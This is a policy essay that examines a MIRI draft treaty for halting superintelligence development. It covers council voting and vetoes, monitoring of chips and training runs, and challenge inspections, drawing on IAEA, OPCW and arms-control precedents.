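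Other cases support the second premise. Forethought's note, a rough literature review, cites a dataset of about 300 international organizations in which security organizations were more likely than others to require unanimity. It also suggests that the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, lost the United States as a member because the other states would not give larger countries more votes. Superintelligence looks more like nuclear arsenals than nerve gas here, because both governments treat AI as a source of military and economic power, and neither superpower ever let third countries vote on how many missiles it could keep. The premise is therefore probably right about the core of a halt.

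A government that refuses to be outvoted needs a veto, but that doesn't justify the draft's exclusion of other countries from the council. A council of fifteen in which only the United States and China held vetoes would protect both of them as well as a council with no other members, so the case for excluding everyone else rests on speed.

The number of vetoes matters much more than the number of seats. If each veto-holder independently accepted 90 percent of proposals, two would both accept 81 percent, five would all accept 59 percent, and fifteen only 21 percent. Real governments don't decide independently, but adding vetoes still makes agreement harder, which is a good reason not to give one to every new member. Extra members without vetoes cause far fewer problems, though they lengthen meetings and increase the number of people who see secrets. A large council can still meet urgently.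 The IAEA's 35-member board normally convenes on 72 hours' notice, and its chairman can waive even that in exceptional circumstances.

### States without a seat

The MIRI draft offers governments outside the council rules that two rival governments wrote and can change without asking them. Mayhew's history suggests how the excluded governments would react. In 1956, when twelve countries were drafting the IAEA's statute, India's delegate warned that letting a few industrial states dominate the board would produce "a colonial situation". African governments believed they had been informally promised fair representation, but Morocco stood for one of the unassigned seats at the first election, in 1957, and lost. In 1961 the General Conference adopted an amendment to guarantee Africa more seats, but at the same session it again failed to elect an African country.

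As a remedy, the IAEA's board invited two African states to attend with every right except the vote, and Ghana and Tunisia accepted in 1962. Some board members called this "second-class membership". The MIRI draft has almost the same arrangement, inviting selected states to deliberate without voting, but the IAEA used it as a stopgap while an amendment was pending.

These countries stayed in the IAEA, and many more joined. Scher and colleagues could fairly cite this as support for their view that states will sign up for the benefits of membership. They add that governments will want a halt for its own sake once they understand the danger. Countries outside the council also get the monitoring free, because only council members pay into the regular budget. This may well be enough to persuade a country with no AI industry to join.

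This arrangement is less attractive to India, France, Japan or the United Kingdom, which could mount serious AI projects of their own and would be promising not to. Scher and colleagues leave council membership open because they accept that the permanent members of the Security Council and other strong states will join only if it suits their interests. Taiwan is an even harder case. Scher and colleagues suggest that it follow the agreement without signing it, as it does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which the IAEA inspects its nuclear plants through a three-way arrangement with the United States. Taiwan would then open the world's most important chip factories to inspection without having a vote on the rules, which China could veto.

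Forethought's note lists a low risk of exploitation as the main attraction of unanimity, since a state that can block a decision has little to fear from joining. In a two-member council, only the two members have that protection. Every other state faces the same risk as a minority under majority voting, but has no vote to trade. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* compares a joint project run by a smaller group of countries with one led by the United Nations, and finds the smaller project more feasible and less exposed to deadlock in the Security Council, but also less legitimate. Both projects in that comparison would build advanced AI, and the smaller group would be less likely to include China. The MIRI draft avoids that problem by starting with China.

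It is important to get the council's seats right at the outset because they are so hard to change later. An amendment to the IAEA Statute needs approval by two-thirds of those voting in the General Conference and then formal acceptance by two-thirds of all members. Members agreed in 1999 to enlarge the board again, but the amendment was still not in force in 2026.

### Deadlock between the two

If Washington and Beijing disagree about everything, the MIRI draft leaves the existing limits in place. This is the best answer to the objection that a two-member council would deadlock. It is also an advantage over the Security Council, where a veto usually leaves the offender unrestrained. Under a halt, the ban would already bind both countries, and member states could sanction a violator without waiting for the council.

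A deadlocked council would do more damage over time, because fixed limits weaken as algorithms improve and both governments would have to agree on a new budget each time the old one ran out. Disputes over other issues can also stop a two-country commission from meeting. Russia and the United States used a commission under the New START nuclear weapons treaty to settle practical problems with inspections. In November 2022, Russia called off a meeting days before it was due to start, over a wider quarrel about Ukraine, and three months later it suspended its participation in the treaty. A dispute over Taiwan or trade, or a naval collision, could similarly stop a council on superintelligence from working.

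Intelsat, the organization that built the first global network of communications satellites, offers one way to reduce the risk of stalemate. Under its interim rules, as Forethought describes them, an important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percent, which required support from at least some Europeans. After 60 days the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent, which the United States could get without them, so the Europeans could not block a decision indefinitely by stalling. A halt council could set a similar time limit for lesser matters such as budgets and appointments, so that after two months of stalemate last year's budget continued or a panel of other member states chose between the candidates. Neither superpower would have to risk much of its security to accept that.

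### What happened when the OPCW outvoted Russia

The OPCW says its council has generally worked by consensus, but the war in Syria ended that for the most contentious cases. In November 2017, Russia used its Security Council veto to shut down a joint UN–OPCW investigation into who had carried out chemical attacks there. Seven months later, the OPCW's full membership voted 82 to 24, over Russian opposition, to have the organization's own staff identify those responsible. In July 2020, after the investigators had blamed Syria's air force for three attacks, the council condemned Syria and set it a deadline to declare its remaining weapons. The decision needed 28 votes and received 29, with Russia, China and Iran voting against and 9 members abstaining.

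Russia then lost its own place on the council in November 2023, when more Eastern European countries stood than the region had vacancies and Russia fell short in a vote of the full membership. Under the Convention, one of the region's seats goes "as a rule" to the country with the most significant chemical industry. Russia could reasonably have expected this to protect it, but the wording doesn't guarantee a seat. Russia kept its seat on the IAEA Board, where the outgoing board designates countries based on their nuclear technology.

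Majority voting allowed investigators to name a perpetrator, which a veto had prevented, and 29 of the council's 41 members went on record behind the finding. Russia did not accept it, and the votes turned a technical body into another place where Russia and the West confronted each other. Russia nevertheless remained in the Convention after 2023.

A halt on superintelligence could not count on the same restraint. The OPCW can continue most of its work despite Russia's objections, since inspections take place in many countries and other states pay most of the bills. If a majority imposed a limit that the United States or China refused to accept, that country could withdraw under the MIRI draft with twelve months' notice, taking a large share of the world's AI chips and researchers out of the system. A halt therefore probably requires giving both countries a veto, at least over permanent changes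 to the limits.

### Letting a minority stop a project

Under the IOCCR plan, the executive would resemble the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, whose nine members decided by majority and took no instructions from their governments. National governments would check the executive on key decisions, and a parliament could dismiss it. Harsher penalties for violations would need approval from a larger share of members. Cutting a state off from the most advanced models, for example, would take fewer votes than reducing its access to computing power in general.

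Fewer than half the members could be enough to stop a dangerous project. The plan suggests that around 30 percent of them, or six in an organization of 20 states, should be able to trigger remote off switches, though it allows for a higher threshold, even one above half. A large enough minority could also impose a general pause against the executive's wishes. No great power could then veto action against its own project, whereas the MIRI draft seems to allow such a veto.

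But the coal and steel precedent doesn't suggest that great powers would agree to this. The same six countries that pooled those industries also signed a treaty to pool their armies, and the French parliament rejected it in 1954. Before signing, the American and Chinese governments would see that six states with no AI industry could shut down American or Chinese data centers while losing little themselves.

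The MIRI draft could adopt the direction of the IOCCR's rule but not its numbers. The United States and China would each keep the power to block any loosening of the halt, including approval of a particular training run, but would give up the power to cancel a CTB pause order alone. The order would lapse after a set period, perhaps a month, unless the council renewed it. A pause would delay training by a month even if a government was right that its company's model was harmless, but it would give the other members that time to examine the model in case the government was wrong. The council could also include elected members with votes but no vetoes. Most of them, together with either superpower, could then extend a pause beyond the month.

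## Routine monitoring of chips and training runs

A council can order a pause only if someone knows that a training run is under way. To detect these runs, the CTB in the MIRI draft would have standing access to declared data centers and companies' training plans. It would use this access every day, even when no one suspected a violation. Finding undeclared sites would require other tools, such as challenge inspections.

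### How existing inspectors work

The IAEA checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use through a system called safeguards, which resembles an audit. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement, under which a government declares all its nuclear material and keeps accounts of it. Inspectors measure the material and compare the results with the accounts. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved it. Scher and colleagues cite figures of more than 1,400 cameras, 23,000 seals and 700 declared facilities.

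These checks focused on what governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons program alongside its inspected sites. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement. A state that accepts it also reports related activities, such as making centrifuge parts, and lets inspectors visit more places, usually on 24 hours' notice. The United States and China have never been subject to comprehensive safeguards. As recognized nuclear-weapon states, they open to inspection only the civilian facilities they choose to offer.

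OPCW inspectors deal mostly with private industry. Chemical companies report their production through their governments, and inspectors visit a selection of plants to check the reports. For plants that handle chemicals in the treaty's second-highest risk group, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires at least 48 hours' notice and limits a visit to 96 hours. Most other plants get five days' notice and a one-day visit.

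The INF Treaty allowed continuous monitoring only from outside, for up to thirteen years. American inspectors lived near a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched its gates, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. They could weigh, and in some cases x-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. This "portal monitoring" mattered because the Soviet factory still made a permitted missile that resembled a banned one. Data centers pose a similar problem because the same chips can do permitted and banned work, but inspecting departing vehicles would not reveal which work the chips had done.

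### Registering and tracking the chips

The MIRI draft gives each government 120 days to find every covered chip cluster on its territory, bring it into a declared facility and send the CTB a register. The register lists the chips' locations, types and quantities, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. Each government must update its register at least every 90 days.

Large data centers could stay where they are, but owners of small clusters might have to move them to larger facilities and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Scher and colleagues expect governments to locate the large sites within days or weeks, but moving the small clusters could take longer because space for them may have to be built first. As an alternative, they suggest staggered deadlines of ten days for sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, then another thirty days for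 those with more than 10,000. Monitoring would then begin at the sites where a violation could happen fastest, although a dishonest government would have more time to hide its smaller clusters.

A government would need the CTB's approval to move registered chips. It would have to give 14 days' notice of any transfer, even within its own borders, and inspectors could watch the shipment. The CTB would normally approve sales between members and refuse sales to non-members. Broken chips would count as working ones until the CTB had certified their destruction, so a company couldn't write off good chips as scrap.

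Tracking starts at the factories that make the chips and their memory. If inspectors can't track a factory's output, the factory has to stop making AI chips. Moving chip-making machines, even between members, requires the consensus of the Executive Council. This rule is stricter than the one for chips because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a new factory adds capacity for much longer.

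The nuclear rules are faster but give the inspectorate less control. A comprehensive safeguards agreement gives a state about 30 days to deliver its first inventory. The state must also give notice, normally two weeks ahead, before it exports more than a small quantity of nuclear material, but the IAEA can't forbid the shipment.

### Watching what the chips do

A register shows where the chips are but not what they are computing, and a violation could be over quickly. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of separated plutonium within about a month, roughly the time a state might need to turn it into a weapon. But at the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume for their thresholds, a data center with 100,000 H100s could reach the ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours, so an inspector who came once a day would probably miss it.

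The draft therefore calls for continuous verification at every declared site and lets the CTB choose the methods. These could include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, monitoring functions built into the chips, and meters for power, heat and network traffic. Operators would declare the jobs their chips were running, and the CTB could arrange to rerun some of them to check whether the results matched.

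The CTB could also limit what the chips can do. With 2025 methods, large-scale training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, because the chips constantly exchange results. Slow cables would let a data center keep running finished models but prevent it from training a large new one. This safeguard would weaken if developers learned to train efficiently over slow connections, which is partly why the draft restricts research into decentralized training.

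If the CTB can't establish what a set of chips is doing, the operator must switch them off, and inspectors or other approved methods must keep confirming that they are off. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that this last resort makes monitoring of declared sites technically workable even if every other method leaves doubts. The paper doesn't consider politics, though. Countries would join partly to keep using their chips, and few would sign a treaty that began by switching off much of the world's AI. How often the CTB would need this power depends on how much the other methods can detect.

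### What inspectors could detect

In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-center computing but could after five years of serious effort. They made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers could train large models across several distant sites with little loss of efficiency.

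In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent sources of evidence: security features in the chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Any one of them, fully developed, could expose a violation, so a violator would have to evade all six. But they expect the three technical sources to remain possible to circumvent until researchers make substantial progress, while the three that rely on people could start with little preparation. Their study covers projects that use thousands of chips for months, far above the MIRI draft's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents.

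Most experimental progress in 2026 was with power sensors. Inspectors can own the sensor, so the operator's software can't falsify the reading. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 chip while it ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. From five seconds of current readings, their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. When they disguised the training, detection in the hardest case fell to between 48 and 88 percent, depending on the model. An extra test raised it to at least 98 percent.

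Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried the opposite approach on the same type of chip, training software only on recordings of declared work and having it flag everything else. The software caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The weak point is the recordings. If they leave out some legitimate activity, constant alarms reveal the mistake, but corrupted recordings can keep the software from detecting undeclared work without setting off any alarm. Inspectors would need to supervise the recording closely.

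Fitting a probe to every chip would be a huge job, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested a single meter for a whole facility. In a large training run, the chips alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, which makes the building's power use pulse. In simulations, five minutes of readings were enough to detect at least 96 percent of the runs that nobody had tried to hide. Over a full day, the method detected at least 87 percent of even the best-hidden runs. In small-scale tests, training an equally good model while hiding the run took 93 to 267 percent more computation.

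These numbers are promising for a cheap device, but Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data center, and other equipment with a similar rhythm could set off the alarm. The full-day results are also of little use for judging the largest sites, which could break the ban in a few hours.

Recognizing training is easier than measuring how much computation took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham studied the measurement problem on NVIDIA A100 chips in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026). They found that in the worst case, a power reading alone could not rule out hidden work larger than the machine's declared capacity, because the energy used per operation varies so much. When inspectors could also rerun the declared work and impose the tightest restrictions, the share that could stay hidden fell to about 6 percent. If the same share applied to a data center with 10,000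 H100s, it would equal about 590 chips, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in around three weeks. Power meters are therefore worth installing, but at the MIRI draft's low thresholds inspectors would also need evidence from network traffic, rerun jobs and people.

### One training run from report to approval

The company in the earlier example wants to train a model with 10²³ FLOP. By a common rule of thumb, this is enough to train a fairly small language model, with 8 billion adjustable numbers, on about two trillion word fragments. The training would take roughly 28 hours on 1,000 H100s.

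The government's report to the CTB includes an estimate of the computation as well as the code and data. CTB staff examine this material at the data center or through a secure system that logs their access and guards against copying. Two trillion word fragments are too many to read, so staff would have to search the data with software and check samples. They might look for material meant to teach a model to automate AI research. The CTB also approves in advance a set of small changes the company may make during training.

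American and Chinese inspectors check the code against the CTB's whitelist of permitted techniques. An unlisted technique could be a sign of banned research. The inspectors may not remove data or storage devices. Either side can withhold its written consent or demand changes, and Article IV of the draft sets no deadline for an answer and doesn't limit the grounds for refusal. Reviewing a one-day computation could therefore take weeks, and either country could stall a competitor without explaining why.

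The CTB can ask for checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, but in a 28-hour run it would have little time to test one before training finished. To allow time for testing, the CTB could require scheduled stops as a condition of approval. It also receives the final model and can test it at its own facilities or in a monitored data center. Other governments may get a summary of the results but can't access the model unless its owner agrees.

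### Checks on researchers

Better algorithms could make a permitted amount of computation dangerous, so the draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and research on better AI chips. The CTB would ban some of this research and monitor the rest. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

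Each government would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighboring fields and punish violations. Internationally, American and Chinese officials could interview people who had worked on restricted topics, and the CTB could track where those people worked. The two countries could also place auditors inside high-risk organizations, such as former AI laboratories.

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the leading AI companies employed about 5,000 researchers, based partly on the contributors named in six companies' publications. Inspectors could plausibly interview that many people. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few researchers developing a different kind of AI on ordinary computers would be much harder to find. An official from the researcher's home country may also sit in on the interview to prevent misconduct, but few people would report a secret government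 project in front of that official.

These checks also assume that people do the research. But an existing model could do some of it on monitored chips, and a sensor would detect only ordinary inference. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. By late 2026, AI was doing a growing share of the research at leading laboratories. Inspectors would now have to find out what existing models were working on, as well as whether anyone was training a new one. Scher and colleagues warned that this monitoring would become harder, and perhaps impossible, as AI improved.

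### Company secrets and military data

An inspector who reruns a company's computing jobs could learn the trade secrets behind its models. Several researchers therefore want software to do the checking, so that no foreign official sees the data.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device on the cables that connect a data center to the outside world. The device computes hashes of everything that passes through, which are short codes that identify the data without revealing it, and sends inspectors only the hashes. Inspectors can later select some of the hashes and require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility, where software checks it against the rules. If an operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding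 at least one false record. The operator can see everything the device sends to inspectors, and can therefore confirm that no secrets are leaking.

Nobody has built the device yet, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. The device would make it hard to get the results of undeclared work out of the building, but would not directly stop the work.

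The secure facility could be a neutral data center that both sides oversee. *AI Verification* (Harack 2026) explains that existing technology already does part of this job. "Confidential computing" uses features of modern chips to run a program on private data without exposing the data. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated a way for organizations to inspect a program together and then run it on data they keep hidden from each other. Harack thinks this is probably secure enough for commercial models but would not trust it to protect state secrets from a determined attack by the United States or China. That would take a stronger system, which engineers have yet to build.

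The draft would let military and intelligence data centers admit fewer foreign inspectors and rely more on automated monitoring. Governments would probably insist on this, but it means using the least proven technology in the buildings best suited to hiding a project. Scher and colleagues also worry that other members would see the special treatment as unfair.

Nuclear safeguards include a comparable concession, since a state can withdraw material from inspection for a permitted military use such as submarine reactors. Under a halt, the safest course would be to keep large AI clusters out of sensitive buildings. The draft already includes a partial step, a request that governments avoid housing AI chips with unrelated computers. Where separation is impossible, a military may at first accept no more than meters and network taps at the edge of the site, on the INF model.

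### Parallel checks by the United States and China

The two superpowers would run their own checks on compliance, using satellites, intercepted signals and other intelligence. All members would promise not to interfere with these methods, in language borrowed from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The CTB would have to give the two governments everything it received or produced, including registers, monitoring data and inspection results. Article X forbids it to filter or withhold anything.

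This rule protects each superpower against a CTB that overlooks or conceals a violation by the other. But it would also give Washington and Beijing access to whatever the CTB learned about an Indian or French company. IAEA safeguards agreements, by contrast, oblige the agency to take every precaution to protect commercial secrets. The rule also conflicts with the draft's promise to protect whistleblowers' identities. Negotiators would need to add an exception for whistleblowers' names, and preferably another for trade secrets irrelevant to compliance.

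### Powers without a precedent

Most of the monitoring powers have some precedent, but nearly all of them go further than the original.

| Proposed power | Closest precedent | What would be new |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Register of chip clusters | Nuclear material accounts | Companies may have to move their hardware |
| Approval of chip transfers | Advance notice of nuclear exports | The agency can refuse, even within one country |
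| Monitoring of chip factories | INF portal monitoring | Production stops if inspectors can't track it |
| Continuous monitoring of data centers | IAEA cameras, sensors and seals | Inspectors check what private companies compute, including in the United States and China |
| Consent before training | IAEA approval of some reactor designs | Two governments can refuse private work in any member state |
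| Checks on researchers | Interviews with plant operators under the Additional Protocol | Inspectors track where individuals work |
| Unfiltered reports to two governments | Exchange of missile-test data under START I | The data includes other countries' secrets |

The proposals differ most on the last three steps in this list, which involve people and private work more than hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that seven call for on-site inspectors. Only four require an authority's approval before training, and two, both co-written by Scher, would monitor researchers' employment.

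Prior approval is the largest step. National regulators use it routinely. American slaughterhouses, for instance, can't operate unless government inspectors are present. But those inspectors apply their own country's law, and companies can challenge their decisions in domestic courts. The nearest international example is a clause in the IAEA's Statute that lets the agency approve reactor designs, but only in projects that it supports or that governments ask it to safeguard. The agency may consider only whether the reactor would further a military purpose and whether it would meet health and safety standards and allow effective safeguards. The comprehensive safeguards agreements that came later let inspectors examine a design but not reject it.

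Prior approval is hard to avoid in a halt, because a banned run could be over before anyone could object. The treaty could make approval less open-ended than in the MIRI draft by requiring inspectors to answer within 30 days and to base any refusal on the compute limits, the whitelist or inadequate access to the code and data. If one country's inspectors failed to answer in time, the decision would pass to the CTB. The United States and China could still block a run that broke the rules, but neither could delay a foreign competitor just by not answering.

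## Challenge inspections of suspected hidden sites

Power meters and cameras in declared data centers can't detect chips that a government never declared. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find sites as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. At the efficiency they assume, a site of that size could reach the ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours. A site a tenth as large, which satellites might well miss, would need about 12 days. Sending inspectors is the surest way to settle a suspicion about such a site.

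Routine inspections check only sites that a government has declared. The IAEA can also request a special inspection, which may extend to undeclared places, when a state's own information leaves doubts. The agency normally needs the state's agreement, but its board can require the state to grant access without delay if it decides that access is essential and urgent. A challenge inspection usually starts when another government makes an accusation and asks the inspectorate to visit a suspected site, declared or not, at short notice.

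### Green-light and red-light rules

Under a green-light rule, a challenge inspection takes place only if enough council members vote for it, while under a red-light rule it goes ahead unless enough members vote to stop it. The choice matters most when many governments would rather not take sides. Suppose 15 members of a 41-seat council favor an inspection, 10 oppose it and 16 abstain. If the deciding vote requires a majority of all members, neither side has the 21 votes it needs, so the inspection fails under a green-light rule but goes ahead under a red-light rule.

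The Chemical Weapons Convention has a strong red-light rule, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it. Under Article IX, any member state can request an inspection of "any facility or location" in another member state's territory. The council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention's scope. Stopping it takes three-quarters of all 41 council members, or 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. If both sit on the council, the inspection goes ahead if at least nine other council members abstain or vote against stopping it.

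Under the green-light rule in the *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996), an inspection can start only if 30 of the council's 51 members vote for it within 96 hours. Negotiators raised the threshold from a simple majority late in the talks to win over China, but it is still lower than the 34 votes the council needs for other matters of substance. Once the inspection is under way, inspectors send the council a progress report within 25 days and continue unless a majority of all members votes within 72 hours to stop them.

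The MIRI draft allows a challenge inspection only if its Executive Council approves it by consensus. Scher and colleagues, who wrote the draft, say they modeled the mechanism on the Chemical Weapons Convention, and they quote the Convention's right to inspect any location. But under the Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless that treaty's Executive Council votes to stop it.

| | MIRI draft | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test-ban treaty |
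| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Votes | Every council member must approve | 31 of 41 to stop | 30 of 51 to approve |
| Vote for the suspected state | Yes, if it is on the council | No | No |
| Time for the council to decide | No deadline | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| Arrival or access | Access within 24 hours of the council's decision | Team may arrive 12 hours after the state receives notice | Team arrives within six days of the request |
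| Choice of inspectors | Accuser and accused both approve them | Director-general | Director-general |
| Limit on use | 20 a year in each state | Accuser may have to pay for an abusive request | One at a time in each state; penalties for abuse |

### A hidden cluster on a military base

Suppose American satellites detect the heat of some 10,000 AI chips at an unregistered Chinese military base, and a technician who worked there confirms it. The roles could equally be reversed.

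Under the MIRI draft, the United States can first ask China for an explanation. China has 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. If China replies that the building houses a weather-forecasting computer, the United States can ask the council for a challenge inspection. China is a council member, and Article X does not take away the vote of a member under suspicion, so China can block the inspection of its own base without giving a reason. In the five days China had to reply, the hidden chips could have completed four training runs at the ban threshold.

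Once the council calls for an inspection, the draft sensibly requires the state to open the site within 24 hours. Until then, officials from another member may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. In this case the council would never call for the inspection, so those rights would never begin. China could also protect an ally in the same way, since a request to inspect a base in a third country needs Chinese consent too. Even after a yes vote, the inspected state has to approve the inspectors, which would give it a second veto if approval were case by case, but not if the CTB had agreed lists of names with every member in advance.

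The United States would still have its satellites and other national technical means, which China has promised not to obstruct, and it could look for more insiders willing to talk. It might cite Article V, which requires governments to give inspectors timely access to relevant facilities while they gather their chips into declared sites. China would presumably answer that a base with no declared chips isn't relevant. The draft also leaves open measures outside the council, from sanctions to military action as a last resort, that don't need the council's prior approval. As written, the United States could attack the base without anyone's consent but would need China's consent to inspect it. This is backwards, because an inspection could show that the intelligence was wrong while doing much less harm than an attack.

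Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the same request would almost certainly succeed, because China's supporters would need 31 votes from the 39 members still entitled to vote to block it. China would get at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrived.

The test-ban rules would make the outcome uncertain. A request must be based on data from the monitoring network or technical information from a state's own sensors, so the satellite images would qualify but the technician's testimony alone would not. China would have 72 hours to explain itself before the vote. North America and Western Europe have ten council seats and Eastern Europe has seven. Without the American vote, those regions could supply at most 16 of the 30 votes needed, and one of the Eastern European votes might be Russia's. The United States would have to persuade at least 14 governments elsewhere to vote openly for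 a search of a Chinese base, and many of those governments trade heavily with China.

Barring the accused state from voting, as both older treaties do, would not be enough to fix the MIRI draft. If the accuser also did not vote, a two-member council would have no voters left, and the default rule would decide every case between the superpowers. The draft therefore needs a "red light" rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it.

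### Managed access

Military bases contain secrets that have nothing to do with AI, and a government may refuse an inspection just to protect them. The usual compromise is managed access, which lets the inspected state shield unrelated secrets while inspectors check for violations. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state may protect sensitive installations, but it must also make "every reasonable effort" to show that it is complying. If it offers less than full access, it must work out an alternative with the inspectors. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty adds that no state may use this right to conceal a violation.

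The inspection rules in the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex suit searches for chemical weapons. A state may remove papers, cover equipment, log off its computers, and limit inspectors to rooms they choose at random. Inspectors can still look for nerve agent when a computer is covered, but they can't look for AI chips this way because the chips may be inside that computer.

A halt treaty would therefore need its own list, which the MIRI draft lacks. The draft only requires inspectors to take "absolute care" with sensitive information. The list could be fairly short, because the draft prohibits having more than 16 H100-equivalents at an undeclared site, whatever they are computing. Inspectors would need to identify the hardware but would not need to read any data. They could open randomly selected cabinets, compare serial numbers with factory records and measure the building's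 power supply with every screen switched off.

Delay is a bigger problem, because chips could be moved before inspectors enter. The Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex allows up to 108 hours between the team's arrival in the country and its entry to the site. Ten thousand H100s in standard servers weigh around 160 tonnes, so moving them would take a convoy, which guards at the gates or a satellite could see. A thousand would fit in a few trucks. The MIRI draft's 24-hour timetable and searches at the exits suit this problem better than the Convention's timetable does, if foreign officials can reach the gates quickly.

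### North Korea's refusal in 1993

The best-known attempt to inspect a hidden site based on foreign intelligence failed. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion. The agency's samples suggested that it had done so several times. American satellite photographs also showed two apparent nuclear waste storage sites that North Korea had not declared. In February 1993 the agency's director-general, Hans Blix, formally asked for a special inspection of both.

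North Korea refused to let the inspectors into the two sites, saying they were military and unrelated to its nuclear work. After seeing the photographs, the board gave the government a month to comply. North Korea instead announced in March that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended the withdrawal in June but never let the inspectors in, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon.

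Scher and colleagues mention the case as an example of how the IAEA benefits from national intelligence. It also shows the limits of a right to inspect, since inspectors cannot enter a site if soldiers block them, whatever the voting rule. Under the 1998 U.S. law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, the president can also deny an inspection that might threaten national security.

The request was still useful because North Korea had no veto on the board and had to refuse openly. By April the board had reported it to the UN Security Council. An open refusal is stronger evidence when innocent governments have little reason to refuse. Suppose other states think there is a 30 percent chance that a base hides a violation. If guilty governments refuse inspections 95 percent of the time and innocent ones, fearing for their other secrets, refuse 60 percent of the time, a refusal raises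 the estimate only to about 40 percent. If good managed access reduced innocent refusals to 10 percent, a refusal would raise it to about 80 percent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why other states would learn so little from a veto in the MIRI council, which a member could use for many reasons without having to give one.

### Why nobody has used the chemical procedure

No state had requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Governments have had reasons to request one. Leaked material suggests that Sudanese authorities built a secret stock of chlorine weapons, tested chlorine bombs and drew up a list of targets. Any member could respond by requesting a challenge inspection, as The National (2026) pointed out.

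In late November 2026, the case was still at an earlier stage. The OPCW's director-general said some members had asked Sudan for clarification and her staff had offered technical help, according to Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026). Sudan sat on the council examining the allegations, though allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026) reported that it would lose the seat in May 2027. The Convention would bar Sudan from voting on an inspection of its own sites, a protection the MIRI draft doesn't have.

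The OPCW's explanation is that the procedure dates from a different security and political environment, and that governments now ask for other kinds of mission. Its staff have carried out such missions in Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Members also use the milder clarification procedure. The OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) records that France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom sent Russia a joint request in March 2026, and that Russia replied within eight days. France wrote again in May.

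Because of these alternatives, Britain and Germany didn't need a challenge inspection to identify a poison. Both were treating victims of nerve agents in their own hospitals and could invite the OPCW to take samples, although Germany's patient, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, had fallen ill in Russia. But such invitations don't explain why no country demanded a challenge inspection in Syria, where the suspected government controlled the sites. In April 2018 the United States and its allies bombed what they said were Syrian chemical weapons facilities. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) discusses an arms-control expert's question about why Washington didn't ask for an inspection if it knew enough to aim missiles.

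One likely reason is that an accuser has to show some of its evidence, which can expose an agent or reveal what a satellite can see. The United States first imposed sanctions on Sudan's army chief over chemical weapons in January 2025 without publishing evidence. Sudan later complained that Washington had bypassed the OPCW, according to Arms Control Today's *Sudan Army Said to Use Chlorine as Weapon*. The accuser also risks that inspectors will find nothing, perhaps because the suspect has had days to clean up. The suspect can then claim innocence and accuse the accuser in turn.

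These reasons would be at least as strong under a halt, because military AI projects would be among the most closely guarded targets of American and Chinese intelligence. A red-light rule is therefore necessary but probably not enough. Governments also need a way to request an inspection without starting a diplomatic crisis, and annual quotas have provided one. A 1986 agreement between European and North American states required each to accept up to three inspections of its military activities a year, with no right of refusal. American officers inspected a Soviet exercise the following summer. The INF Treaty gave each superpower 20 short-notice inspections a year for its first three years, without a council vote.

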